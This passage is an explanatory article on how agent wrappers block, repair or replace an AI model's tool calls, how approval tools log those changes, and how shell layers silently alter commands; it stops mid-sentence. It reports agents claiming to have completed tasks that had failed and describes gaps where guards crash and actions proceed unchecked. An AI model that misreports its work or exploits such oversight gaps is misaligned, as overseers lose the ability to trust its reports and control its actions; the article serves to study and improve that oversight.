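# Assigning responsibility when wrapper code changes an AI agent's actions

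## The step between a proposed action and an executed one

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions, such as running commands, changing files, querying databases and sending messages, to finish a task somebody has set. Most agents today combine a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text, with ordinary code that connects the model to the rest of the world. This code is the wrapper, which developers also call a harness or a scaffold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

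The wrapper can pass on the action the model proposes, block it, edit it, or replace it with a different one. So when an agent earns a high score, receives a reward in training, or destroys somebody's data, the credit or blame may belong to the model, the wrapper, or the combination of the two, and the result alone rarely shows which.

Writers use "scaffolding" and "harness" differently. In Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), "scaffolding" means the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" means the code that runs the model. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) see little use in this distinction because the running code keeps reassembling the instructions, so they use one term for both. Their term excludes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine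 its behaviour), its training data, and the environment the agent works on, such as a codebase or a customer database. They acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp, since developers train models with particular harnesses.

### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The wrapper builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is only structured text naming a tool and its arguments. In one of Bolin's examples, the tool is a command shell and the argument is `cat README.md`, a command that prints a file. Nothing runs until the wrapper parses the text and executes the command. The wrapper then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message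 with no tool call, which may take hundreds of rounds.

A language model keeps no memory from one query to the next, so the Codex wrapper sends the conversation so far with every query. This matters for attribution because the model's only information about its own past actions comes from text the wrapper supplied.

Many agent loops execute a call as soon as the model produces it, as *Think Before You Act* (2026) points out. Others first pass the call through a guard, the part of the wrapper that decides whether to permit a proposed action. In *Agentao* (2026), a design for such a wrapper, the model can propose an action, and the surrounding program decides whether, how and under what constraints to carry it out. A guard can be a few lines of code or a second model. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act*, uses both. Code checks facts in the tool records, and a separate decision model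 answers questions that depend on the conversation but never picks the action.

Besides guards, a sandbox can restrain an agent by limiting which files and network addresses a command can reach. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, but tools from outside servers have to supply their own protection. Gertler and colleagues keep sandboxes and permissions separate because a command can stay inside its sandbox and still delete something it had no authority to delete.

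### Proposal and execution in symbols

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, give a notation that keeps the two actions separate. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $e_t$. The wrapper takes a raw signal from it, turns that signal into an observation, and assembles a context $c_t$ out of the goal, the observations and its own stored notes. The model $M$ then produces an output $y_t$, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the context:

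$$y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The wrapper interprets $y_t$ and executes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to its next state according to a transition rule $T$:

$$e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$$

The model's output does not appear in the second formula. The environment responds only to $a_t$, and the model responds only to $c_t$, which the wrapper writes. The proposed action is the part of $y_t$ that requests something, before any other code processes it. The executed action is $a_t$, which reaches the environment and takes effect there.

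One model output may lead to several actions, or to none if the wrapper blocks the call or the model only wrote a message. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual for a feature that pauses an agent while a person reviews its calls, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to archive old orders and then delete them. The model makes three calls in one turn. One reads data and runs immediately. The other two, which write the archive file and delete the rows, wait for separate decisions. A reviewer who rejected the file but approved the deletion would destroy the orders with no copy left, although the model had proposed both archiving and deleting them.

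The symbol for an action can mean different things in different papers. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) uses $a_t$ for the model's action, and a layer after the model either executes that action or returns a message that the model can see. One symbol is enough because that layer never edits an action, so any action that runs is the one the model wrote. If a wrapper can alter a call, a log with a single "action" column is ambiguous, because the entry could be either the call the model wrote or the call that ran.

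### One call, four outcomes

Suppose a company tells an agent to clear out its old customer records. The model proposes to delete the record of every customer whose last order came before 2024. The wrapper can handle this call in at least four ways.

| Case | Proposed action | Executed action | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | `delete_records(last_order_before="2024-01-01")` | the same call | pass |
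| (b) | the same | none; the model receives a message with the reason | refusal |
| (c) | the same | `delete_records(last_order_before="2019-01-01")` | repair |
| (d) | the same | `archive_records(last_order_before="2024-01-01")` | replacement |

An intervention is any case where the wrapper does not execute the proposed action as written, so (b), (c) and (d) are interventions and (a) is not.

When a wrapper refuses an action, nothing is executed. The model may or may not be told why, and some refusals look like success to the model. In Google Cloud's *Callbacks*, a manual for code that developers attach to an agent, a sample function skips the tool and returns a made-up result, "ok", to the model. Google suggests this for testing or for reusing stored answers, which is fairly harmless. But if the company's wrapper did this here, the model would have the same evidence that the records were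 gone as in case (a).

A repair edits a malformed or faulty proposal and executes the edited version. In case (c) the fault is the date, assuming the company's rules allow deletion only for customers who have not ordered since 2019. Human reviewers in LangChain can make such edits, and by default the model then receives a note that a human replaced the call and that the call in its history is not the one that ran. If the developer switches the note off, the repair is silent, as in case (c), and the model's context pairs the broad call it wrote with the result of the narrow call that ran. LangChain advises reviewers to edit conservatively because a large change may lead the model to reevaluate its approach and run the tool more than once.

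The guard may also check a different version of a call from the one a repair produces. Anthropic documents "hooks" for its coding agent Claude Code, small programs that run just before a tool call and can allow it, deny it, send it to the user or rewrite its input. In one mode, a server also reviews calls, but it reviews the input the model wrote rather than the input the hook returned. Claude Code may therefore deny the rewritten call, and the model can then reissue it in its new form for review. An investigator may thus face three versions of one call (written, checked and run), and a record that a guard approved "the call" does not show which version it approved.

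A replacement executes a different action that the wrapper chose. The line between repair and replacement is partly a convention. LangChain's reference for the same review feature lets an edit change the tool's name as well as its arguments. A change of name is a natural point at which to call the action a different one, but a reviewer who keeps the email tool and changes the recipient has also altered nearly everything that matters about the email. In the extreme case, there may be no proposal to replace. Google Cloud also shows a function that skips the model and supplies a tool call in its name, so the log contains a call under the role "model" that no model produced.

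Masking works earlier. The wrapper removes the forbidden action from the model's options before the model chooses, for instance by leaving `delete_records` off the list of tools. Claude Code does something similar on a small scale. When it runs without an interactive session, it offers the tool for asking the user a question only if some program is there to receive that question. After masking, the wrapper may execute every proposal as written, so a run can contain no interventions even though the wrapper shaped each choice in it. A language model can still write a call to a tool that is missing from the list, and the wrapper then has to refuse it. Changing the list in the middle of a conversation also discards cached computation, as Bolin explains.

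All of these changes are deliberate, because a person either wrote a rule to make them or chose them during review. Wrappers also change calls by accident. For example, a shell command can lose or gain a backslash on its way to the program that runs it, which also makes $a_t$ differ from $y_t$. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) measures this kind of fault.

An accident can also cancel a deliberate refusal. In LangChain's review feature, a developer can write a test that selects which calls need review, and the test runs again when the agent resumes. If it no longer selects the call, the tool executes and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. The code runs as its developer wrote it, but the reviewer does not get the outcome they chose. An intervention is deliberate because somebody meant that particular call to change in that way, not merely because a rule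 exists.

### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and separates four senses of responsibility: causing something, holding a role with duties attached, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. People who train and test agents face two further questions, about measurement and training, that this list does not cover. For an agent with a wrapper, "who is responsible?" therefore combines at least four questions: which component caused the outcome, which one a measurement describes, which one a training update changes, and which person or company must answer for the outcome.

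They differ in case (d) if some of the customers in those records had asked the company to erase their data and the law required it to do so. The model proposed deletion, but the wrapper archived the records instead, so the company still has those customers' names.

Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was a cause of an outcome, not whether it was the main one. They suggest counting it as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the outcome is "the records moved to the archive", the model's proposal, the wrapper's rule and a working archive tool together suffice. They would not suffice without the proposal or without the rule, so the model and the wrapper are both causes. If the outcome is "the agent's run left the data unerased", the rule is a cause because it stopped a deletion that was about to happen. The proposal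 is not, since it was the one step that would have erased the data. The answer depends on how the outcome is worded, so an investigator has to settle the wording before applying the test.

Suppose a tester runs a task to find out whether an agent destroys customer data, and the wrapper stops the model's `delete_records` call. The agent passes if the tester checks the database, where nothing was destroyed, but fails if the tester checks the model's tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the final state of the environment the outcome and the record of the run the transcript. It adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. The pass in the database is therefore a system score, which applies to this model combined with this wrapper. Zhang and colleagues build their measures for such pairs. Only the tool call, as the model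 wrote it, is evidence about what the model would have done if the wrapper had not intervened.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, which is the rule or model that gives a probability to each action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what followed an action, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more probable. Hugging Face explains that part of an agent's policy lies in the model's weights and part of its behaviour comes from the prompts, tools and loop around them, but training updates only the weights.

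Suppose the reward in case (d) is 1 if the old records have left the live database and nothing is lost. Archiving earns that reward. If the training program then credits it to the text the model wrote, the model becomes more likely to write `delete_records` in this situation, because of a result that `archive_records` produced. The wrapper's rule doesn't change, so nobody would notice a problem until the model ran in a wrapper without that rule and deleted the records.

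**Answerability.** Neither the model nor the wrapper can have a duty to the customers. Porter and colleagues observe that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, whereas institutions can have legal duties and incur liability. They argue that AI systems cannot be morally responsible either, because they cannot choose not to act as they do, and that the only responsibilities they can have are tasks. In this example, the company had the duty to erase. The engineer who wrote the rule may have been told never to let the agent delete anything. If so, the task was badly assigned by one of the criteria that Porter and colleagues propose, because a person's task should not conflict with their other duties, and this one conflicted with a duty to erase.

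Whether legal liability requires a causal contribution is open to dispute. Porter and colleagues hold that it does, but *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same senses of responsibility to safety-critical systems, allows for vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for another without having contributed to the outcome. For example, an employer may pay for an employee's mistake. On that view, the company could owe compensation for an archiving rule that one employee wrote and no manager saw, and a complete technical account of what the model proposed and the wrapper executed would not change who pays.

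## Recording the proposal, the change and the execution

An investigator can separate the model's part in an action from the wrapper's only if, while the agent ran, the wrapper logged both the model's original call and the changed version. Rerunning the agent afterwards is a poor substitute, because the model's output is partly random and the database has since changed.

A usable record of one tool call has six fields. The table shows them for case (c), with invented details. In that case, the model proposed deleting every customer whose last order came before 2024, and the wrapper changed the date to 2019.

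| Field | Entry for case (c) |
|---|---|
| Context | The full text sent to the model, including instructions, tool list, the user's request and the company's retention policy; the model's name and version |
| Proposal | Call 17, as the model wrote it: `delete_records(last_order_before="2024-01-01")` |
| Decisions | Rule `retention-limit`, version 7, changed the date; permission check, version 3, examined the edited call and allowed it |
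| Execution | `delete_records(last_order_before="2019-01-01")`, started at 14:02:11 |
| Result | 312 records deleted |
| Reply to the model | "312 records deleted", with no notice of the edit |

The call number lets an investigator match each proposal to its own execution when one model response contains several calls. Claude Code passes the same identifier to the hooks that run before and after a tool call.

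### Deleting one field at a time

If the record omits the proposal, the decisions field still shows that a rule changed the date, but not what the original date was. The model may have proposed deleting customers who last ordered before 2020, a small overreach, or deleting every customer. Testers also can't calculate the attempt rate, the share of test cases in which the model proposes a forbidden action, whether or not the action runs.

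Without the context, nobody can tell why the model chose 2024. The user may have typed that date, the model may have ignored a retention policy that gave 2019, or the wrapper may have cut the policy out of a long prompt. The log must include the text that the wrapper sent, because a note of where the text came from can mislead. For example, when a user resumes a Claude Code session, the program reuses the text that most hooks added earlier instead of rerunning those hooks, and Anthropic warns that timestamps and code versions in that text become stale.

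If the log omits the decisions made between the proposed call and the executed call, an investigator can see that the calls differ but can't tell whether a rule, a reviewer or a software fault made the change. If an entry names a rule without its version and an engineer later rewrites that rule, an investigator will judge the old decision by the new text. Each entry should therefore include the rule's version and the version of the call that the rule or reviewer examined.

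If a log records that a call was permitted but leaves out the execution, a reader can't tell whether the call ran once, twice or not at all. LangChain describes how a call can run twice. When a program sends several review answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the other answers can run while their requests still appear as pending. If the reviewer answers those requests again, the tools run a second time.

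If the log omits the result, a reader can't tell whether a call deleted 312 records, deleted none or crashed. The result field should also show where the result came from, because LangChain lets a reviewer answer in a tool's place, and the model receives that answer as a successful result.

The reply to the model matters when the agent reports back. Suppose it tells the user that every customer whose last order came before 2024 was deleted, which is false. The model had the information to get this right if the reply named the 2019 date, but not if the reply was only "312 records deleted". The result field cannot replace a record of the reply, because a Claude Code hook can change a tool's output before the model receives it, while the program's exported usage data still contains the original.

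### How current tools record an edited call

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes a testing framework called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, an approver can be code, a model or a person, and can approve a tool call, modify it, reject it, pass it to another approver or end the test case. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a reviewer can only approve or reject a call, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. LangChain and Claude Code both allow edits.

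| Tool | What an edit may change | Where the two versions are | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, when it runs the tool | Arguments | Proposal in the model output; edited arguments in the approval and tool events | The result of the edited call |
| Inspect, when the agent runs its own tools | Arguments | Both in the approval event; no tool event | Depends on the agent, which receives only the edited call |
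| Claude Code | Arguments | A developer can log both with hooks | The result, and any notice that a hook adds |
| LangChain | Arguments, and in its default mode the tool's name | Proposal in the model's message; edited call in the notice | The result and, by default, the notice |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Nothing | Only the proposal exists | The result, if the reviewer approves |

In OpenAI's system, a reviewer who wants a narrower deletion has to reject the call and wait for the model to propose another. This takes longer but simplifies attribution, because the model wrote any call the reviewer approves. According to OpenAI, code attached to a tool can also reject a call with a message before the tool runs.

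The earliest version of a call in a log may already differ from what the model wrote. Inspect converts arguments to the types a tool expects and fills in default values before an approver reviews them, so a difference between the model output and the approval event doesn't necessarily mean that someone edited the call. Before its hooks run, Claude Code expands shortened file paths. It also inserts the plan's text into calls to the tool that presents a plan to the user, where the model typically leaves the input empty. A log that starts at the hook would show arguments that the model never wrote. Anthropic does not say whether Claude Code's session transcript keeps both the original and edited versions of a call, so developers who need both should log them themselves.

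A recorded approval does not prove that a call ran. For agents that run their own tools, Inspect checks each model response before handing it to the agent, and it has no record of what the agent then does. It checks the calls in order and stops at the first rejection. That rejection discards every call in the response, so the log can show an approval for an earlier call that never ran. Even when Inspect runs the tools, it treats a "modify" decision that lacks a modified call as a rejection. The log still records "modify", so a script that counts those entries as repairs will count too many. For security work, OpenAI advises recording both the decisions and the execution outcomes.

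A missing decision is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. For agents that run their own tools, Inspect does not show approvals by its automatic approver. If a call to one of Inspect's own tools has invalid arguments, it fails before any approver examines it. In the Agents SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, most actions go ahead by default when a hook crashes or times out. If the log for case (c) contained no decision, the guard might have crashed or the developer might never have attached one, and each would need a different fix. A wrapper should therefore log a guard's failure as a separate event.

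Scripts leave a larger gap. In one mode of Codex, the model proposes a single command that runs a script. Inspect's approvers review that command but not the tool calls the script makes on the host machine.

Each approval record in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.approval* includes an explanation and free-form metadata, which a developer can use to identify who or what made a decision. The metadata could hold the rule's version. One of Anthropic's products labels each decision with its source, such as a configuration setting, a hook or a user's rejection. The product also records the size of a tool's result in bytes. The size alone would show that the deletion returned something, but not how many records it removed.

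Developers can export data like this through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logs and traces. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents uses it to export a log event for each prompt, model request and tool result. A beta feature adds a span, or timed entry, for each model request, tool call and hook. A hook's span shows that the hook ran, but an auditor has to check whether the export includes both the original and the edited tool call.

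### When the model's history contains a call it did not write

After each step, the wrapper adds a call and its result to the context for the next step. The call can be either the one the model wrote or the one that ran, and this choice can affect everything the model does afterwards.

LangChain keeps the model's own call in the history. Its default notice of an edit also gives the executed call in full, describes the change as intentional and authorized, and instructs the model not to repeat the original. This leaves the least room for misunderstanding. It also gives the model evidence that a person is reviewing its actions, which may make it behave more carefully from then on.

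Other edits come without a notice. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, when a user approves a call with changes, Claude "sees the result but isn't told you changed anything". The result sometimes reveals the change, as in one of Anthropic's examples, where a hook redirects a file into a sandbox folder and the result names the new path instead of the one Claude requested. But "312 records deleted" doesn't show that the call was changed. The model would proceed as if the customers who last ordered between 2019 and 2024 had been deleted, and might leave them out of the next report it writes.

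An edited call can also enter the history as the model's own. When an Inspect approver modifies a call for an agent that runs its own tools, the agent receives the modified arguments. If the agent builds its history from the responses it receives, it will next send the model a conversation in which the model appears to have asked for 2019. In the earlier notation, $c_{t+1}$ contains $a_t$ in the place of the call in $y_t$, so the next output

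$$y_{t+1} \sim M(\cdot \mid c_{t+1})$$

depends on a call that the model never proposed.

This arrangement makes the model's closing report to the user more likely to be right, because the history agrees with the database. But if the user asks why the model chose 2019, any reason it gives will explain a choice it did not make. If its next task is to delete old invoices, it may copy the 2019 date, and a tester would then record a permitted proposal that resulted partly from the wrapper's correction. A reviewer's mistake could spread in the same way. Once a wrapper has edited a call, later proposals show how the model behaves given an edited history, so a tester who wants to know what the model does without such help should rely on the steps before the first edit.

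Rejected calls can also disappear from a history. When an approver rejects a call from an agent that runs its own tools, Inspect informs the model, asks for a new response and passes only that response to the agent. The agent's own log then omits the rejected call, so an attempt rate computed from it will be too low. The agent may also leave the rejection out of the next context it sends to the model, which could then propose the same call again.

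### Privacy, secrets and storage

A complete log contains the data that an organisation most needs to protect. If `delete_records` returned the rows it removed, the log would hold a copy of every deleted customer record, including those of customers who had asked the company to erase their data.

Blocking or hiding text does not keep it out of the log. When a Claude Code hook blocks a user's prompt, the text can remain in the session transcript and the prompt history. Anthropic warns that such a hook will not keep a secret off the disk. Another kind of hook can remove passwords and keys from the screen, but the original text stays in the transcript.

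Masking a secret in the log makes attribution harder because the logged call no longer matches the call that ran. In Inspect, while approval is active, the built-in tools run a call rebuilt from the text the approver examined, so Inspect reports an error if an argument turns into masked text. In a log, a developer could replace each secret with a consistent label such as `KEY_1`, which would let an investigator see whether an edit swapped one key for another.

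Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, proposes recording a digest, a short fingerprint that software computes from a call's arguments. The proposal is one person's Internet-Draft, which is a working document, not a standard. Just before a tool runs, the software computes the digest again and refuses the call if the digest does not match the approved one, so approval for a refund of 12.00 cannot be used for a refund of 1,200.00. In case (c), the digests of the two calls would prove that something changed, but not that the date changed from 2024 to 2019. Anyone could also work out the date by computing the digest for every date in the past ten years and looking for a match. A digest that depends on a secret key prevents this.

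Storage is the easier problem. Wrappers such as Codex resend the whole conversation with every query, so a log that copies each context in full grows with the square of the number of rounds. If each of 200 rounds adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, the copies come to

$$2000 \times \frac{200 \times 201}{2} \approx 40 \text{ million tokens},$$

compared with 400,000 if the wrapper stores each message once. For each query it can then list which messages it sent and in what order, and save a new version whenever it rewrites one.

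How long to keep a log depends on how late people discover problems. Claude Code deletes sessions from disk after 30 days by default. If the company learned in the sixth week that it had lost customers it meant to keep, the transcript would be gone. Subject to any legal minimum, the company could keep proposals, decisions, versions and executions for years, with personal data in the arguments masked, and full prompts and results for a few months, with fewer people able to read them. Investigators of an old incident would then know what the model proposed and what the wrapper did with it, but might not be able to tell whether the model had made an error or followed a user's instruction.

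## Finding changes that nobody intended

A wrapper that logs every proposal and decision can still miss a change, because it records the command it sent, not the one the next program received. Anthropic once fixed a fault of this kind in Claude Code, whose tool for running shell commands was "mangling" exclamation marks. One affected command was `jq 'select(.x != .y)'`, which keeps the records in which two fields differ. No hook or reviewer had changed the command, so the decisions field of its log entry would have been empty.

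*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* gives a method for finding such changes and measures how often they happen in ordinary work. It tests for "intent-execution correspondence", which holds when the executed action matches the one the model's call denotes.

### One commit message through five stages

Suppose a coding agent on Windows has to save a change with git, a program that keeps a project's history. The model writes `git commit -m 'Handle "empty" input'`, which is correct for PowerShell, the Windows shell. To start PowerShell, the wrapper appends the model's text to `powershell.exe -Command`, as the coding agent Aider does.

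| Stage | What happens | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool serialization | The wrapper takes the command out of the model's tool call | `git commit -m 'Handle "empty" input'` |
| 2. Host wrapper | The wrapper appends the command to its launch line, and PowerShell's start-up code strips the double quotes from that line | `git commit -m 'Handle empty input'` |
| 3. Shell parse | PowerShell splits the command into a program and its arguments | `git`, with the message `Handle empty input` |
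| 4. Process interface | Windows passes the arguments to git as a single line, which git's start-up code splits again | the same |
| 5. Target parser | Git interprets its arguments and makes the commit | the history contains `Handle empty input` |

Git reports success, so neither the model nor the user has any sign that the quotation marks are gone. In tests, 13 models each attempted a similar task three times. All 13 wrote a correct commit command, but only 1 of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 runs the agent claimed to have finished a task that had failed.

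Let $a$ be the action that the model's text denotes, given what the tool's description says about the shell. (In the earlier formulas, $a_t$ was the executed action.) Let $r_i$ be the action that the receiver at stage $i$ parses. The call corresponds if $r_i = a$ at every stage. Otherwise the first divergence is the earliest stage where the two differ:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \min\{\, i \mid r_i \neq a \,\}$$

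For the commit message, FD = 2. An engineer needs this number because the repair for the same damage depends on the stage.

The method treats the model's text, not the user's goal, as the intent. The call would still count as correctly executed if the user had asked for a different commit message. So would a command whose quoting PowerShell rejects, because the fault was already in the text. This definition suits a comparison of model and wrapper, but finding no divergence does not mean that the user got what they wanted. A deliberate edit, like the one in case (c), also makes $r_i \neq a$, so an investigator has to check any divergence against the record of decisions.

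### How a call changes

A stage can remove quotation marks, as in the commit message. The same change turns the JavaScript `console.log("test")`, which prints the word "test", into `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable named `test`.

A stage can also expand text that the model meant literally. In an argument to a Windows batch file, `%PATH%` turns into the machine's list of program folders. In an interactive Bash session, `!x` turns into an earlier command that began with x.

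Truncation cuts a command short. Git Bash, the Windows version of Bash that comes with git, cuts a quoted argument at 8,186 characters, and the older Windows shell `cmd.exe` ends a command at its first line break. Git Bash also merges pairs of backslashes into single ones, a fault the researchers also classify as truncation.

Finally, a stage can drop or split arguments. An empty argument may vanish, and a file name with a space in it may arrive as two names.

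Any of these changes can be silent, with no error flag and no message about parsing or quoting in the result returned to the model. When there is an error, it can be misleading. In another of the researchers' tasks, the agent had to run a test file named `test_app (v2) & more.py`. Thirteen models put the name in quotes, as PowerShell requires, but the launch removed the quotes and PowerShell then rejected the ampersand. Two smaller models that the researchers ran themselves left the quotes out. All 45 first attempts failed, and the 13 models that had written a valid command began revising it.

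### Replacing the program with a probe

Running a suspicious command again to find the change might delete or send something a second time. The researchers therefore keep the wrapper's real launch but replace the program that would execute the command with a probe, which reports what it received and executes nothing. For Bash, they put the probe in a file named by the `BASH_ENV` setting. Bash runs this file before the command itself, so the text the probe reports has already passed through the wrapper. For programs that PowerShell starts, the probe is a small program that lists its own arguments.

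The next step is to compare what the model sent with what the probe received. The researchers run both texts through the receiver's own parser and compare the results, because different texts can mean the same thing. Inside double quotes, Bash treats `"a\\b"` and `"a\b"` as the same word, so merging the two backslashes into one does no harm. Inside single quotes, Bash keeps every backslash, so the same merge changes the command's meaning. `grep 'a\\b'` searches for the text `a\b`, whereas `grep 'a\b'` searches for an "a" at the end of a word.

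The parser comparison gave the same answer as two human annotators on all 115 pairs of texts where the annotators agreed with each other. Plain text comparison marked 15 of the 35 unchanged pairs as changed, and so did a language model given the same two texts for each pair.

If a call failed with an error, the investigator first parses the model's text without running it. If the text doesn't parse, it was wrong when the model wrote it. If it parses but reaches the probe changed, the change probably happened on the path, meaning the stages between the model and the program. If it arrives intact but starts another interpreter, such as Python inside Bash, the fault lies at that inner step.

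A changed call may not be the reason a task failed, so the last step is to replay the recorded run with only the suspect stage repaired. If the run now passes, the change caused the failure. The replay runs the model's recorded commands in a fresh sandbox without querying the model, so randomness in the model's output can't affect the result.

The researchers tested this step on their own benchmark, IEC-Bench. Many of its tasks come in pairs that differ in one piece of text, and the text in one version triggers a known fault. A pair counts as lost if the agent passes the harmless version and fails the other. Of the 173 lost pairs with a changed call, 137 passed after the repair. None of the 187 without a changed call did. If the repair had also fixed the model's own mistakes, a pass after repair would not show that the path had caused the failure. Of the 36 pairs with a changed call that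 still failed, 22 failed at an action that no stage had changed. In another 12, the agent had given up after a misleading error, so the recording held no later commands to replay.

The researchers also planted faults at known stages. Of 168 attempts, 30 changed what the program received. In all 30, the first divergence was at the stage with the planted fault. The other 138 triggered no alarm.

### A second fault behind the first

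Suppose an engineer fixes stage 2 of the commit example by encoding the command so that PowerShell receives every quotation mark. When the engineer retries the commit, the history still contains `Handle empty input`.

The repair worked, but PowerShell 5.1 has another fault at stage 4. It passes git the line `"Handle "empty" input"` without escaping the inner quotes, so git's start-up code drops them. The first divergence has therefore moved from stage 2 to stage 4. While stage 2 was stripping the inner quotes, none reached stage 4, so nobody could have found the fault there by looking at the outcome.

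On this kind of launch, the path caused 69 of the lost pairs in IEC-Bench. Repairing the host wrapper alone recovered 31 of them, repairing the process interface alone recovered none, and repairing both recovered all 69. The other 38 failures (55.1%) therefore appeared only after the first repair. That percentage comes from one launch with two faulty stages and is weak evidence about agents in general, but it shows why an engineer should run the probe again after each repair.

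### How often calls change in practice

The main data are 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made in 261 working sessions over 11 weeks. Six developers at one company ran the sessions, all on Windows. The researchers classed 11,982 of the calls as at risk. A Bash command was at risk if it had a pair of backslashes, an embedded block of text or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell command was at risk if it passed a program an empty argument or one with quotes, backslashes or spaces.

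| Measurement | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk calls that changed | 1,199 of 11,982 | 10.0% |
| At-risk calls that changed in Claude Code's Bash tool | 902 of 7,491 | 12.0% |
| At-risk calls that changed in PowerShell | 297 of 4,491 | 6.6% |
| Calls with merged backslashes that ran without a reported error | 535 of 663 | 80.7% |

The 12.0% rate applies only to risky commands in one tool. Across all 47,828 calls, about 2.5% changed. These changes were still widespread, occurring in 65 of the 199 sessions that had an at-risk call.

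The 80.7% covers only calls that ran before the developers installed a repair tool. It counts commands that did something other than what their text meant, whether or not they caused harm. Truncation is easier to notice, and all 11 truncated commands in the same comparison failed with an error.

These rates may not apply elsewhere. Two outside developers on Windows had the same kinds of change in only 5 of 605 and 2 of 52 at-risk calls. On Linux, wrappers that passed the command to Bash as a single argument delivered it intact every time, including in 161,214 Codex calls from outside developers. Wrappers that handle commands in other ways can still change them on Linux. Public benchmark runs of Terminus-2, an agent that types its commands into an interactive terminal, included 245 batches of keystrokes that contained a tab or an expandable exclamation mark. When the researchers typed these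 batches again, 186 of them changed.

All ten wrappers in the study changed at least one call. For Gemini CLI and DeepSeek Harness, however, the evidence is 2 changes among 20 test strings that the researchers chose to cause trouble. This is enough to show that a fault exists, but not to estimate how often it occurs.

Tools without a shell can have the same problem. The researchers tested 22 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and 10 of them changed a test value. When told to write a file named `a:b` on Windows, a file server wrote the data into a hidden stream attached to a file named `a` and reported success.

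### Errors that point to the model

The company's sessions contained 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parse error. By the researchers' method, the path caused 306 of these errors, the model caused 84, and an inner interpreter was involved in 36. In all 306, the agent received an error message about its own text, although that text was valid. Retrying eventually worked for 162 of them and used 3.9 times the tokens of one clean request. The agent gave up on 30 after retrying and never retried the remaining 114.

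A person or model that reads the transcript later is in the same position as the agent, since the transcript shows the command and the error but not what each stage received. The researchers measured the effect with a published method in which a language model reads a whole transcript and names the agent and step at fault. The method attributed 97 of 102 failures (95.1%) to the agent's model and none to the path. According to the human labels, the path caused 56 of them.

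The paper's summary describes this as 95.1% of "the production failures", which is broader than the evidence supports. Every failure in the sample had returned an error, so the sample excluded silent changes. The researchers sampled separately from each verdict of their own method, so 56 of 102 does not estimate how often the path is to blame in production. They began with 117 failures, kept the 102 on which both annotators agreed, and let evidence from execution override the annotators where it was available. When prompted in two other ways, the same judge attributed 49 and 45 failures to the path, but 20 of these attributions were wrong each time.

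The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an old model. A stronger one might notice clues in the transcript, such as an error on line 40 of a 30-line command, which must come from text that the wrapper added. Even a stronger model couldn't recover what a stage had received. With the probes, the researchers' method found 54 of the 56 failures that the path had caused and wrongly blamed the path for one of the other 46.

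### Repairing the path

The researchers' repair tool, INTACT, sends a command through a channel that the faulty stage does not parse. In Claude Code, for instance, it puts the command in a file and has Bash run the file. If no channel can carry the command unchanged, INTACT refuses it and tells the model why. Adding quotation marks works poorly because the next stage may strip or misread them. Requoting every argument fixed only 3 of the 30 planted faults, whereas INTACT fixed 17 and refused the commands in the other 13.

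Such a repair makes a log harder to interpret. In the company's sessions, INTACT rerouted 3,577 calls, 227 of which would otherwise have changed. In all 3,577, Bash received different text from what the model wrote, so an investigator who compared the texts would count thousands of edits that left the action the same.

A repair can also reverse a comparison between models. On 135 tasks that required a chain of tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more than Hermes-3 when the calls went directly to the tools. When the calls went through one PowerShell launch, Qwen solved 2 fewer than Hermes-3. With INTACT on that launch, Qwen solved 5 more than Hermes-3.

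INTACT runs inside a commercial desktop agent, so its developers have a stake in the problem looking serious. Anthropic has since confirmed part of the problem. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's release notes, lists a fix in early December for long Bash commands that were truncated when they reached Git Bash on Windows. On the Pro and Max plans, Claude Code now either delivers these commands whole or refuses them with a message. The fix deals with truncation, whereas the silent changes in the company's sessions came from merged backslashes.

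### Models that adapt to a faulty wrapper

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested another possible remedy, telling the model about the fault. They gave models 56 small tasks, each to be solved with one Bash command, and checked the resulting files and data. They ran each command directly, then again inside `bash -c "..."` without protecting its special characters. A command sent to another machine can pass through an extra layer like this, and a real remote connection reproduced the damage almost exactly. In half the runs, the prompt told the model about the extra layer but gave no advice on quoting.

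For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the number of tasks passed out of 56 was:

| | Command run directly | Command run through the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model not told about the layer | 53 | 17 |
| Model told about the layer | 31 | 51 |

An ordinary evaluation would compare 53 with 51 and conclude that the extra layer hardly matters. The other two cells separate that small difference into the damage to an unchanged command and the model's compensation for it:

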